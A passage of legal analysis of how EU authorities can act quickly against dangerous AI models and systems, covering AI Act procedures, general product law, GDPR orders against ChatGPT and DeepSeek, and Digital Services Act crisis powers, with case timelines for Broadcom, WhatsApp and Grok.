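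Even if a court accepted an implied power, that power would come from the AI Act itself. Article 5(3) would only describe the power and could not relax the conditions that the Court of Justice set. The Commission should therefore meet those conditions in every decision, even where Article 5(3) does not mention them. For example, it should explain why the damage would be irreparable or intolerable for the public, and set an end date for the measures.

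The condition that a measure must preserve the existing situation also affects the choice of order. If a dangerous new version came out last week, an order to return to the previous version fits this condition well. A ban on a model that thousands of companies have used for a year fits it less well, although the public interest might still justify the ban.

A provider that receives an order can ask the EU courts to annul it and argue that Article 5(3) is unlawful. The order remains binding unless a court suspends or annuls it. The Commission could reduce the legal risk by also basing its decision on Article 93, provided that it meets the conditions of both articles. If the court then found Article 5(3) unlawful, the decision might still be valid under Article 93.

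### How long interim measures take in competition law

Competition cases give some idea of how quickly the Commission can order interim measures, but there are few of them. In *IMS Health Inc. v Commission of the European Communities* (2001), the President of the Court of First Instance suspended a Commission decision ordering interim measures while he considered the company's application. The Commission next ordered interim measures in 2019, against Broadcom, a US maker of chips for modems and television set-top boxes. Its next case was the one against Meta.

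In the Broadcom case, the Commission objected to contracts that required customers to buy exclusively or mainly from the company. On 26 June 2019, the Commission opened formal proceedings and told Broadcom that it intended to order interim measures, Jonvel reports in *After Almost Two Decades the EU Commission Finally Revived Interim Measures*. It issued the order on 16 October, 16 weeks later.

This leaves out the preparatory work. *Statement by Commissioner Vestager on Commission decision to impose interim measures* puts the start of the investigation in October 2018, so the whole process took about a year. During that time, the Commission requested information from Broadcom and other companies, and Broadcom replied in writing and at an oral hearing.

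The WhatsApp case began after Meta banned other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the interface businesses use to connect to WhatsApp. The Commission opened its investigation on 4 December 2025 (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*). It announced in February 2026 that it intended to order interim measures, but did not order them until 9 June, almost 27 weeks after opening the investigation.

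| Step | Broadcom | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| Formal opening | 26 June 2019 | 4 December 2025 |
| First notice of possible interim measures | 26 June 2019 | February 2026 |
| Interim decision | 16 October 2019 | 9 June 2026 |
| Time from opening to decision | 16 weeks | Almost 27 weeks |
| Time to comply | 30 days | 5 working days |
| Maximum duration | 3 years | 3 years |

A change in Meta's policy caused part of the delay in the WhatsApp case. On 4 March, Meta readmitted the other assistants but charged them a fee. The European Commission considered that the fee had the same effect as the ban and sent Meta a second set of objections in April. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that the order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and that Meta said it would appeal. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published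 by EU Commission* adds that the full decision rejected Meta's claim that the fees restored meaningful access.

A model provider could cause a similar delay by releasing a slightly different version just before the Commission acts. The Commission would then have to check whether the new version still posed the same risk. In the Broadcom case, the Commission also prohibited other practices with an equivalent effect. An order against a model could similarly cover any version with the same dangerous capability.

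Both cases were fast for competition law. Kirkwood cites a study for the Commission that found ordinary investigations into anti-competitive conduct take almost four years on average. But she notes that the Italian and Brazilian authorities had secured exemptions from Meta's policy by February 2026, four months before the Commission's order.

Even 16 weeks would be too long to wait if a model were helping criminals attack hospitals. The Commission should be able to act faster under the AI Act than under competition law, because it does not have to define a market or show that a company dominates it. A missing safety test can also be much easier to identify than an abuse of market power. The Commission would still need evidence of the danger, which could be hard to gather quickly if the provider disputes the facts.

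## Acting against AI systems built on the model

National authorities cannot order a model off the market, but they can act against many of the AI systems that companies build on it, and the AI Office can act against the rest. Legislation gives both this power directly, so orders against systems are safer from legal challenge than interim measures against a model. But each order covers only one system, so it achieves less.

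### Who supervises which system

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes the division of work between the member states and the Commission as a hybrid model. Article 75 sets out this division for AI systems. Before the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office could supervise a system only if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. The amended article makes the AI Office's competence exclusive and extends it to two further groups. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, this applies from 2 August 2026.

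The first new category consists of systems from another company in the model provider's corporate group. A developer therefore cannot shift supervision of its chatbot to a national regulator by transferring the chatbot to a subsidiary in Dublin.

The second category consists of systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who made the model. If a large online marketplace adds a shopping assistant made by an unrelated company, the AI Office supervises that company as the assistant's provider. If the marketplace only uses the assistant, a national authority supervises the marketplace, because the AI Office is responsible for deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same corporate group as the provider.

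Some systems stay with national authorities even if the model's developer made them. The European Commission reproduces the exceptions:

- systems related to products under certain EU product laws, such as medical devices
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions
- systems for the administration of justice

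If a model developer also sells a system that keeps a power grid stable, a national authority has to deal with a fault in that system. The exceptions do not apply to systems built into very large platforms.

### The AI Office's powers over systems

Articles 75a to 75d, which the Digital Omnibus added, give the AI Office more tools against systems than it has against models. *Article 75a*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the Office all the powers of a national market surveillance authority under the AI Act's enforcement section, and powers from Regulation 2019/1020, the general EU law on product checks. The Office can use these powers before it opens an investigation.

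The most useful of these powers in the first hours of an emergency may be the power to make a company keep its data and documents, because companies often delete logs on a fixed schedule. The AI Office can also order a company to give it access to a system and explain how it works. During an inspection, officials can question staff and seal rooms and records, but only at premises in the EU. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but may not review whether the investigation is necessary.

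#### The ordinary procedure

Normally, the AI Office first sends the company preliminary findings and explains the measures it is considering. It then adopts a decision establishing the infringement and, where relevant, ordering the company to end it within a reasonable period. The company can offer commitments instead, and the AI Office can make them binding. Article 75c expressly allows a fine for breaking such a commitment, whereas the rules for models do not.

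The AI Office must notify the market surveillance authority in each country concerned before it restricts, withdraws or recalls a system. It does not need that authority's consent, and Article 75 sets no waiting period. Some countries have not appointed an authority, so the AI Office may have nobody to notify there. A company might call the missing notification a procedural error, but a court would be unlikely to block an EU measure because a government was late to appoint an authority.

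#### Provisional orders

The AI Office can order a company to stop supplying a system before the ordinary procedure ends, even though none of the new articles mentions interim measures. It can do so because Article 75a gives it the measures in Article 16(3) of Regulation 2019/1020, which include preventing a product from being made available, immediately withdrawing or recalling it, and warning its users.

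A company could object that using the Article 16(3) measures against its system bypasses its right to preliminary findings. Recital 33 of the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation partly supports this objection, because it prohibits the AI Office from using a general power to avoid the limits on a related specific one. But the recital also lists the Article 16(3) measures as an example of powers that the new articles do not restrict. The AI Office can therefore probably stop a dangerous system first and complete its findings later.

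The AI Office might also rely on the provisional measures in Article 79, which are part of the same enforcement section. Article 16(3) is the simpler choice, because Article 79 was written for an authority with a single national market and the AI Office would have to adapt it.

The company has the same right to a hearing as a model provider facing a request under Article 93, with the same exception for urgent cases. The recall of a popular chatbot would have to go to the College of Commissioners, as would the withdrawal of a leading model.

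#### Penalties

A company that ignores an order against a system risks the same maximum fine as a model provider that ignores a request under Article 93. The AI Office can also impose a penalty for every day of delay. The daily maximum is clumsily worded but appears to be 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion, that would be about €6.8 million a day.

Breaching interim measures against a model carries no such penalties. If most of the harm comes from the provider's own chatbot, the AI Office can therefore act more safely against the chatbot than against the model. API customers would keep their access to the model in the meantime, and the Commission could prepare an Article 93 request to address that access.

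### Which infringements an authority can rely on

An authority can usually issue an order under the AI Act only if the Act has been infringed, and in November 2026 few kinds of infringement are possible. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex, the national procedure for dangerous systems should cover high-risk systems, systems that involve a prohibited practice, and systems that breach the transparency rules and present a risk. The high-risk requirements do not apply before December 2027, which leaves prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules.

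The hospital tool from the earlier example may belong to neither group, even if it suggests dangerous drug doses. The authority would do better to use the EU's medical device law, which has its own procedure for devices that present an unacceptable risk.

From 2 December 2026, the list of prohibited practices will also cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can breach these bans without intending its system to be used this way, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures.

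These bans could apply to a tool like Grok. The AI Office would be responsible for Grok because it is built into X. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* notes that responsibility for prohibited practices depends on the system and where it operates, so a national authority would deal with a small company's standalone "nudification" app built on someone else's model.

### The national procedure

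Suppose a small company builds a companion chatbot on another developer's model. The chatbot pretends to be human and encourages lonely users to harm themselves. The company has breached the transparency rules, and its chatbot endangers health.

According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, a market surveillance authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must check the system against all the requirements of the Act, but the article sets no time limit for doing so. If the authority finds a risk to fundamental rights, it must also inform and cooperate with the national bodies that protect those rights.

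If the system breaches the Act, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days, or less if a product law requires it. If lives are at risk, for example, the authority can demand a correction within 24 hours. The company must correct the system everywhere in the EU, even though the order comes from one country.

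The company could end the transparency breach by telling users that they are talking to a machine, but the chatbot might still encourage self-harm. The authority would then need another legal basis for keeping the chatbot off the market. It could examine whether the chatbot uses prohibited manipulative techniques or exploits vulnerable people, or rely on the general rules for dangerous products.

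#### Provisional measures and notification

If the company does not take adequate action in time, the authority must adopt provisional measures to prohibit or restrict the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states without undue delay. The notification identifies the system and its supply chain and describes the alleged breach, the risk, the measures and the company's arguments.

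The Commission and the authorities in other member states have three months from receipt of the notification to object. If none of them does, the measure counts as justified, and those authorities must also restrict the system without undue delay. A ban in one country can therefore extend to the whole EU without a Commission decision.

If there is an objection, the Commission consults the national authority and the company and decides whether the measure is justified. According to the European Commission's *Article 81* page, it has six months from the original notification, not from the objection. If another state objects on the last day of the three-month objection period, the Commission has only about three months left to decide.

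| Step | Ordinary infringement | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| National evaluation | No time limit | No time limit |
| Company's deadline to act | Set by the authority, at most 15 working days | The same |
| Objections | Within 3 months of receiving the notification | Within 30 days |
| Commission decision after an objection | Within 6 months of the notification | Within 60 days |

For example, an authority orders the companion chatbot's provider to act by 22 March 2027. The provider does nothing, so the authority bans the chatbot the next day and notifies the other states, which receive the notification immediately. They can object until 23 June. If one does, the Commission must decide by 23 September.

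#### The ban during the review

The chatbot stays banned in the first country throughout this period, because neither an objection nor the Commission's review suspends the ban. The state has to lift it only if the Commission finds it unjustified. The company can ask a national court for protection before the Commission decides.

In an emergency, the six-month period delays an EU-wide solution but not protection in the country that acts first. Users elsewhere are less well protected, because if the company ignores its existing duty to correct the system across the EU, each of the other states must act itself or wait for the procedure to end. An authority that discovers an urgent danger should therefore send its evidence to the other states' authorities at once, so that they can start their own evaluations.

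Article 81 does not specify what happens if the Commission misses its deadline. The national measure presumably stays in force, because the state must withdraw it only if the Commission finds it unjustified.

### Systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous

A provider can follow every rule and still sell a dangerous AI system. For example, a recruitment tool could pass all the required tests but later turn out to reject pregnant applicants because of an unusual pattern in their CVs. According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, an authority can require measures against such a system after evaluating it and consulting the national body that protects fundamental rights.

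The authority sets the deadline, and the 15-day maximum does not apply. The member state must immediately inform the Commission and the other states. The Commission then reviews the measure even if nobody objects, and it can propose a different one. Its decision has no time limit.

Article 82 covers only high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that define these systems, so an authority probably cannot use the article before 2 December 2027. The same is true of Article 80, which deals with providers that wrongly classify their systems as not high-risk. An authority can order such a provider to comply with the high-risk requirements. If the provider fails to take adequate action, the provisional measures and review under Article 79 follow.

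### Urgent powers under general product law

Regulation 2019/1020, which Article 74 of the AI Act extends to AI systems, may fill some of this gap. Article 16 of the Regulation requires authorities to act, even without an infringement, if a product is liable to endanger its users' health or safety when they use it as intended or in a foreseeable way.

Article 19 goes further for products that present a serious risk, meaning one that calls for rapid intervention. Authorities must either ensure that nobody can supply such a product or, if nothing else would effectively remove the risk, have it withdrawn or recalled. They must base their decision on a risk assessment that considers the likelihood and severity of harm. They then inform the Commission through the EU's rapid alert system.

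Under these rules, an authority could act against the companion chatbot's encouragement of self-harm as well as the missing notice. The authority would not have to wait for the company to miss a deadline, because Article 19 does not require an earlier order.

The company could argue that the AI Act replaces these general rules. Regulation 2019/1020 applies only where no other EU product law regulates the same aspect of market surveillance more specifically, and Articles 79 and 82 of the Act deal specifically with dangerous AI systems. The company could add that if Article 82 covers only compliant high-risk systems, the legislators cannot have wanted authorities to ban other compliant systems under a different law.

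This argument is plausible for ordinary risks but weaker for serious ones, because neither article deals with cases that need rapid intervention. An authority can reduce the legal risk by also relying on an infringement of the AI Act if it finds one.

Authorities can also use Regulation 2019/1020 if the company is outside the EU and does not respond. Under Article 14, they can require the company to remove content from a website or display a warning, as a last resort against a serious risk. If it does not comply, they can require other online service providers to restrict access to the site.

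### Asking the Commission to act against the model

A national authority that traces a fault to the underlying model cannot act against the model itself. But Article 88(2), reproduced by activemind.legal, allows it to ask the Commission to use its powers over models, which range from information requests to recalls.

The request must be necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its own tasks under the AI Act. An authority investigating three medical tools with the same fault could easily show this, but one that simply considers a model too powerful could not. Only market surveillance authorities can make the request, so a hospital or police force would have to take its evidence to one of them first.

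Article 88 sets no deadline for the Commission's reply and does not oblige it to act. The authority has stronger rights under two other provisions, and it should choose the one that fits what it needs:

- If it needs information about the model to complete an investigation of a high-risk system and cannot get it from the provider, it can turn to the AI Office under Article 75(3). The AI Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days.
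- If it suspects an infringement involving a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask for an assessment under Article 75(2a). The AI Office must state within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it will not.

Four months is too long in an emergency, so the authority should also telephone the AI Office and send it the evidence. No provision prevents it from doing so. A good request under Article 88 would identify the model and version, include the dangerous outputs and the steps to reproduce them, and explain why measures against individual systems are not enough. If the authority's tests find the same fault in two products from unrelated companies, it can show that the model is the likely cause.

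While it waits for an answer, the authority can order the three medical tools off its market under the law that applies to them. It can lift the orders once the developer has corrected the model.

### How many states have a working authority

Member states had to appoint their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025. In November 2026, 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reported, citing Politico, that 16 of the 27 states had missed the deadline. Six of them (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) had still not chosen an authority, and the other ten had taken only preliminary decisions. The remaining 11 states appear to have completed their appointments.

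Earlier counts show a similar pattern. In March 2026, the Commission's official list contained single points of contact for eight member states, according to a European Parliament research paper cited by Shadow AI Watch (2026). By 17 June, artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026) listed the situation as clear in nine states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six. Austria, for example, had set up a service desk to answer companies' questions but had not appointed anyone to enforce the rules.

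By contrast, the law firm CMS writes in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that the member states have complied. The two views probably differ because they are based on counts of different things. Most states already have many authorities that check particular products or sectors, and these can become responsible for AI in their own fields. A state can therefore have dozens of authorities on the list and still lack one for a general chatbot.

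An authority that has been appointed may still be unable to handle an emergency, because it also needs staff who can test AI systems and powers under national law to impose penalties. The number of states whose authorities are fully ready could well be lower than 11.

In Estonia, for example, the delay may last until after the election due in March 2027. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that the justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, expects the necessary decisions at the start of the next parliament's term. She partly blamed the changes to the AI Act and would prefer a central EU authority.

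The European Commission can start infringement proceedings against states that have not appointed an authority. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, has asked it to do so. These proceedings usually take months or years, so they would not help in a current emergency.

If a state has no market surveillance authority, nobody there can use Article 79 to ban a dangerous system or ask the Commission to act under Article 88. Residents depend on an authority in another country, on other laws, or on the AI Office if it supervises the system. An authority in another country can start the procedure against a chatbot available across the EU, but not against a tool used only in Austrian schools, because that tool is not on its market.

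### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

National authorities issued their best-known orders against AI services under data protection law, not the AI Act. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT in 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. Both times it relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows authorities to limit or ban the processing of personal data.

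#### ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. It also criticised ChatGPT's inaccurate answers about people.

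The order was the Garante's first public step in the case. The Garante's president signed it alone under an urgency procedure, without hearing from OpenAI first. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, remained available there.

On 11 April, the Garante listed the changes it required from OpenAI before it would lift the order. They included a clear privacy notice, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the block.

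#### DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked the two companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, for what purposes and where they stored it, and gave them 20 days to answer. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante considered this reply completely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data with immediate effect.

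The app had disappeared from Italian app stores the day before, but according to press reports at the time, people who had already installed it could still use it. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights. The order was addressed to the two companies and concerned their handling of personal data, so it did not stop anyone from running a downloaded copy of the model.

| | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
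|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 58(2)(f) GDPR | Article 58(2)(f) GDPR |
| Starting point | Data leak on 20 March 2023 | Information request on 28 January 2025 |
| Order | 30 March 2023 | 30 January 2025 |
| Time to order | 10 days | 2 days |
| Duration | Service returned after about 4 weeks | No end date announced |
| Effect | OpenAI blocked the service in Italy | App missing from Italian stores, but existing copies still worked |

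#### What an authority could repeat today

The Garante could move quickly because the GDPR had applied for years and did not require it to wait for the companies to miss a deadline. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, an authority must complete an evaluation and give the company time to act before it can impose a ban. Even if it set a one-day deadline, it would struggle to act within two days, as the Garante did in the DeepSeek case, unless it already had the evidence.

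Data protection law can be used only if the problem involves personal data. It suited both Italian cases, but it would be a poor basis for stopping an agent that attacks power stations. The authority would have to find a data protection breach and show that limiting data processing was a proportionate response to that breach, even if its real concern was the attacks.

The Garante would also find it harder to repeat its 2023 order against ChatGPT. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so any national data protection authority could act against it directly. OpenAI has since made an Irish company responsible for its European users' data, so the Irish authority is now the lead supervisor. The Garante could still act on its own in exceptional circumstances under Article 66 of the GDPR, but only in Italy and for no more than three months.

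## Using the Digital Services Act against large platforms

Under Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can act against a very large online platform or search engine throughout the EU in a crisis, without having to show that the company has broken a rule. However, its decision would apply to the service and not to the AI model behind it.

### What counts as a crisis

Article 36 defines a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or significant parts of it. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the article in full.

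Suppose a social network with 60 million monthly users in the EU has built an assistant on the developer's model from the earlier example. A chemical plant on the Danube explodes, and the authorities in three countries tell people not to drink tap water. The assistant tells users that boiling the water makes it safe, but boiling does not remove the chemicals. The explosion would probably meet the definition of a crisis, and the assistant's answers make the threat to public health worse.

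The Act does not specify how serious a threat must be or how large an area it must affect. Recital 91 only gives examples, including armed conflicts, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics (discussed in DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach*). The recital also mentions emerging conflicts, so the Commission does not have to wait until people have come to harm.

The crises in these examples all begin outside the platform. It is less clear whether a model can itself cause the crisis, for example if a new version of the assistant starts giving users working instructions for a nerve agent. The definition does not exclude such a case, and examples in a recital cannot narrow the definition. The Commission could also point to the danger of a terrorist attack by someone who follows the instructions.

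Some serious harm falls outside the definition. If the assistant's bad investment advice ruined thousands of people, the Commission would struggle to call this a threat to public security or public health.

### How the Commission adopts a crisis decision

The Commission can use Article 36 only if the European Board for Digital Services recommends it. According to the text of the Act published by the Council of the EU, the Board decides by simple majority, with one vote for each member state. The Commission chairs the Board and cannot vote, but it can request a recommendation, and the Board must then vote within 48 hours.

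The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's recommendation but is not obliged to act on it. The decision would have to go to the College of Commissioners, as would a decision to withdraw a leading model. The Commission can save time by drafting the decision while the Board votes.

The decision can require one or more companies to do any of the following:

- assess whether and how their services contribute significantly to the threat, or are likely to do so
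- choose and apply effective and proportionate measures against that contribution
- report to the Commission on the assessment and the measures, by a certain date or at regular intervals

In the example, the social network might find that 40,000 users had asked the assistant about tap water. It could block the assistant's answers on this subject and show the authorities' warning instead. The Commission could ask for a report every two days to check whether the false advice had stopped.

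The Act does not expressly give companies a hearing before a crisis decision, as it does before a fine. They could still invoke their right to be heard under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission could ask for a company's comments during the Board's 48 hours without adding any delay.

### Limits on the decision

The required actions must be strictly necessary, justified and proportionate. The Commission must consider how serious and urgent the threat is and how the measures might affect people's rights. It must also give the company a reasonable period to take the measures.

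The measures can last at most three months. On the Board's recommendation, the Commission can end them early or extend them by up to three more months. The Act's reference to "a period" of extension suggests that the Commission can extend them only once. Measures that start on 14 January 2027 would then have to end by 14 July. If the crisis continued, the Commission would probably need a new recommendation and a new decision.

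The social network chooses the specific measures, so the Commission cannot order it to switch off its assistant. If the network only put a small warning under each answer, the Commission could discuss this with the network and, after consulting the Board, require it to review the measure. But the network would also choose the replacement, and might choose a filter when the Commission would have preferred a shutdown.

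The Commission must publish the decision, and it must report to the Board on its monitoring at least once a month. It must also report to the European Parliament and the Council every year, and in any case three months after the crisis ends.

#### Penalties for ignoring a crisis decision

The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, twice the percentage that the AI Act sets for model providers. Its rules on fines do not mention crisis decisions, but the Commission could treat a refusal to comply with one as an infringement of Article 36. It would first have to send the company preliminary findings and give it at least 14 days to respond.

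The Act also allows penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The Commission cannot impose them directly on a company that breaches a crisis decision, because Article 76 does not list such decisions. It would first have to adopt a decision finding that the company had not complied with the Act. A company that ignored a crisis decision would therefore face no penalty for at least two weeks.

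### The origin of the crisis mechanism

The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Services Act included only voluntary crisis protocols. The EU institutions added the binding mechanism in March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, while negotiating the final text. According to DSA Observatory, the addition followed an EU ban on the Russian state broadcasters Russia Today and Sputnik that required platforms to block their content.

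In April 2022, 38 civil society organisations objected to the draft mechanism, then called Article 27a. They argued that the Commission could declare an EU-wide emergency on its own, that the definition of a crisis was vague, and that the measures could last for years unless a court intervened. *Civil Society To EU*, published by the digital rights group Access Now, warned of "far-reaching restrictions on freedom of expression".

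The final text answers two of these objections. The Commission now needs the Board's recommendation, and the measures have a time limit. DSA Observatory considers the definition still too vague, and expects the Commission's monitoring and talks with the companies to influence which measures they choose.

The objection about free expression is strongest when a measure also blocks lawful information. An assistant that refused to discuss a war at all would withhold accurate news as well as propaganda. A filter for false advice about drinking water would restrict much less.

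The Commission appears never to have used Article 36. It must publish every crisis decision, so any use would probably have been noticed. Without a precedent, nobody knows how the EU courts would interpret "serious threat", or whether the Board would reach a majority within 48 hours.

### What a crisis decision can do about a model

Even if the social network switched off its assistant, the developer could still sell the model through its API. The hospital tool from the earlier example would keep working, and so would downloaded copies of the model and the same assistant on a smaller platform that the Commission has not designated.

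The Commission can address several companies in the same decision, so if five very large platforms used the model, it could require all five to act. This would be most useful if the danger came from what ordinary users see. It would help much less against criminals who use the model's API to attack power stations. Such attacks might well amount to a crisis, but no designated service would be contributing to them. A very large platform could remove posts in which the criminals shared their methods, but the attacks could continue.

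The advantage of a crisis decision over interim measures under the AI Act is that the Commission can adopt such a decision without accusing anyone of an infringement. It could therefore adopt one if a very large platform offered its users the model from the earlier waterworks example, whose developer had broken no rule.

The Commission can use the AI Act alongside a crisis decision. It could require the platform to limit the assistant and ask the developer to restrict the model under Article 93 of that Act, while the AI Office uses its own powers over systems inside very large platforms.

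### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that it is the first AI chatbot to be given this status. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts and can also search the web.

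OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. Article 36 is in the same section of the Act as these duties, so the Commission probably cannot address a crisis decision to OpenAI before then.

The four-month delay also prevents the Commission from using designation as an emergency measure. If another chatbot became dangerous today, the Commission would have to establish how many users it had, then adopt the designation and wait four months. It could not designate a chatbot with 40 million users in the EU, however dangerous the underlying model was.

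#### Chat and search

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT a crisis decision would cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that only some ChatGPT users use the search function, and that the chat function does not necessarily search the web. They compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging service. The designation decision on ChatGPT, however, does not appear to separate the two functions.

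Under Article 34, OpenAI must assess the risks of its service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a related system. But Article 36 mentions only "services", so OpenAI could argue that a crisis decision covers only search. The Commission could reply that it designated ChatGPT as a whole. To be safe, the Commission should explain in any crisis decision how the search function contributes to the threat, for example by repeating false health advice from unreliable websites.

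#### New powers of investigation

The designation also gives the Commission more ways to investigate ChatGPT, including inspecting OpenAI's premises and ordering the company to explain its algorithms. But under Article 79(5) of the Digital Services Act, the Commission may use what it learns from information requests, interviews and inspections only for the purposes of that Act. If an inspection revealed a fault in the model, the Commission would have to request the information again under Article 91 of the AI Act to use it in an AI Act case.

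### Other urgent tools

#### Voluntary crisis protocols

Under Article 48, the Board can recommend that the Commission draw up voluntary protocols with platforms for emergencies that affect public security or public health. Smaller platforms can also take part. The platforms might agree to display official information prominently, name a contact person for emergencies, or assign more staff to reports of illegal content. Each protocol should state when it takes effect, how long it lasts, and how the participants will protect free expression.

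A protocol for AI assistants could, for example, have them show official warnings during a disaster. It would help only if the platforms had agreed on it and tested it beforehand.

Joining is voluntary, but independent auditors check every year whether very large platforms have kept their commitments. According to the DSA Observatory, a platform that breaks them could eventually be fined for failing to mitigate its risks.

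#### Interim measures

Article 70 allows the Commission to order interim measures against a very large platform or search engine if the Commission has made a prima facie finding of an infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to the service's users. The order must have an end date, but the Commission can renew it.

Interim measures under Article 70 are usually the better tool if the company appears to have broken the Act and the Commission knows which function has to stop. The Commission does not need the Board's recommendation, and the choice of measures is not left to the company. The Act expressly allows fines and daily penalties if the company disobeys.

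Unlike under the AI Act, the Commission can order these measures only in proceedings that may lead to a finding of non-compliance, so an official should have the decision to open proceedings ready. The damage must also threaten the service's users, which the AI Act does not require. This clearly covers a person who drinks contaminated water on the assistant's advice, but it may not cover a hospital if criminals used the assistant to plan an attack on it.

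#### Court-ordered access restrictions

As a last resort, a national court can temporarily block a service. Under Article 82, the Commission can start this process only if it has exhausted its other powers under the Digital Services Act and the infringement continues, causing serious harm that no other EU or national law can prevent.

The process has several stages:

1. The Commission gives interested parties at least 14 working days to comment on the measures it intends to request.
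2. It asks the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the company is established, to act under Article 51(3).
3. The coordinator requires the company's management to adopt a plan to end the infringement.
4. If this does not work, and the infringement involves a criminal offence that threatens people's lives or safety, the coordinator can ask a court to restrict access.

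The restriction lasts four weeks. The court can allow the coordinator to extend it in four-week periods and sets the maximum number of extensions. The restriction is very poorly targeted at a fault in a built-in assistant, because the court might have to block the whole social network. The order must not unduly restrict access to lawful information, so a court would probably expect the authorities to have tried to stop the assistant first.

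| Tool | Main conditions | Who chooses the measures | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis decision (Article 36) | Serious threat to public security or public health; recommendation from the Board | The company | Board votes within 48 hours; measures last at most 3 months, plus an extension of up to 3 months |
| Crisis protocol (Article 48) | Extraordinary circumstances affecting public security or public health; voluntary participation | The participants, in advance | Set in the protocol |
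| Interim measures (Article 70) | Proceedings; apparent infringement; urgent risk of serious damage to users | The Commission | No deadline for the decision; specified duration, renewable |
| Access restriction (Articles 51 and 82) | Continuing infringement and serious harm; other powers exhausted; criminal offence that threatens life or safety | A national court, at the coordinator's request | At least 14 working days for comments; 4 weeks per restriction, renewable |

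### The Grok investigation

The Commission's investigation into Grok, X's built-in chatbot, gives some idea of how quickly it uses these powers. From 31 December 2025, many users asked Grok to undress women and children in photos. According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, which cites the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women on X in nine days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

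X first restricted the function on 8 January 2026. IO+'s *EU to investigate Musk's Grok AI over illegal content diffusion* (2026) reports that X announced further restrictions on 14 January. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January.

| Event | Date | Days since the first wave |
|---|---|---|
| First wave of images | 31 December 2025 | 0 |
| X restricts the function | 8 January 2026 | 8 |
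| X announces further restrictions | 14 January 2026 | 14 |
| Commission opens proceedings | 26 January 2026 | 26 |
| No final decision yet | 3 December 2026 | 337 |

The Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced Grok's risks, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before introducing new functions. Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that limiting some functions to paying subscribers changed nothing.

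#### Whether the Commission could have acted sooner

Article 36 would have been a poor fit because the images, though a grave violation of people's rights, were not an obvious threat to public security or public health. Article 34 also lists the protection of minors and gender-based violence separately from public health, which suggests that the legislators considered them separate issues.

Interim measures would have suited the case better. When the proceedings opened, Евроком's *ЕК обяви ново разследване срещу чатбота Grok на Илон Мъск* (2026) reported that they allowed the Commission to take such measures. IO+ adds that the Commission threatened to do so if X did not make meaningful changes.

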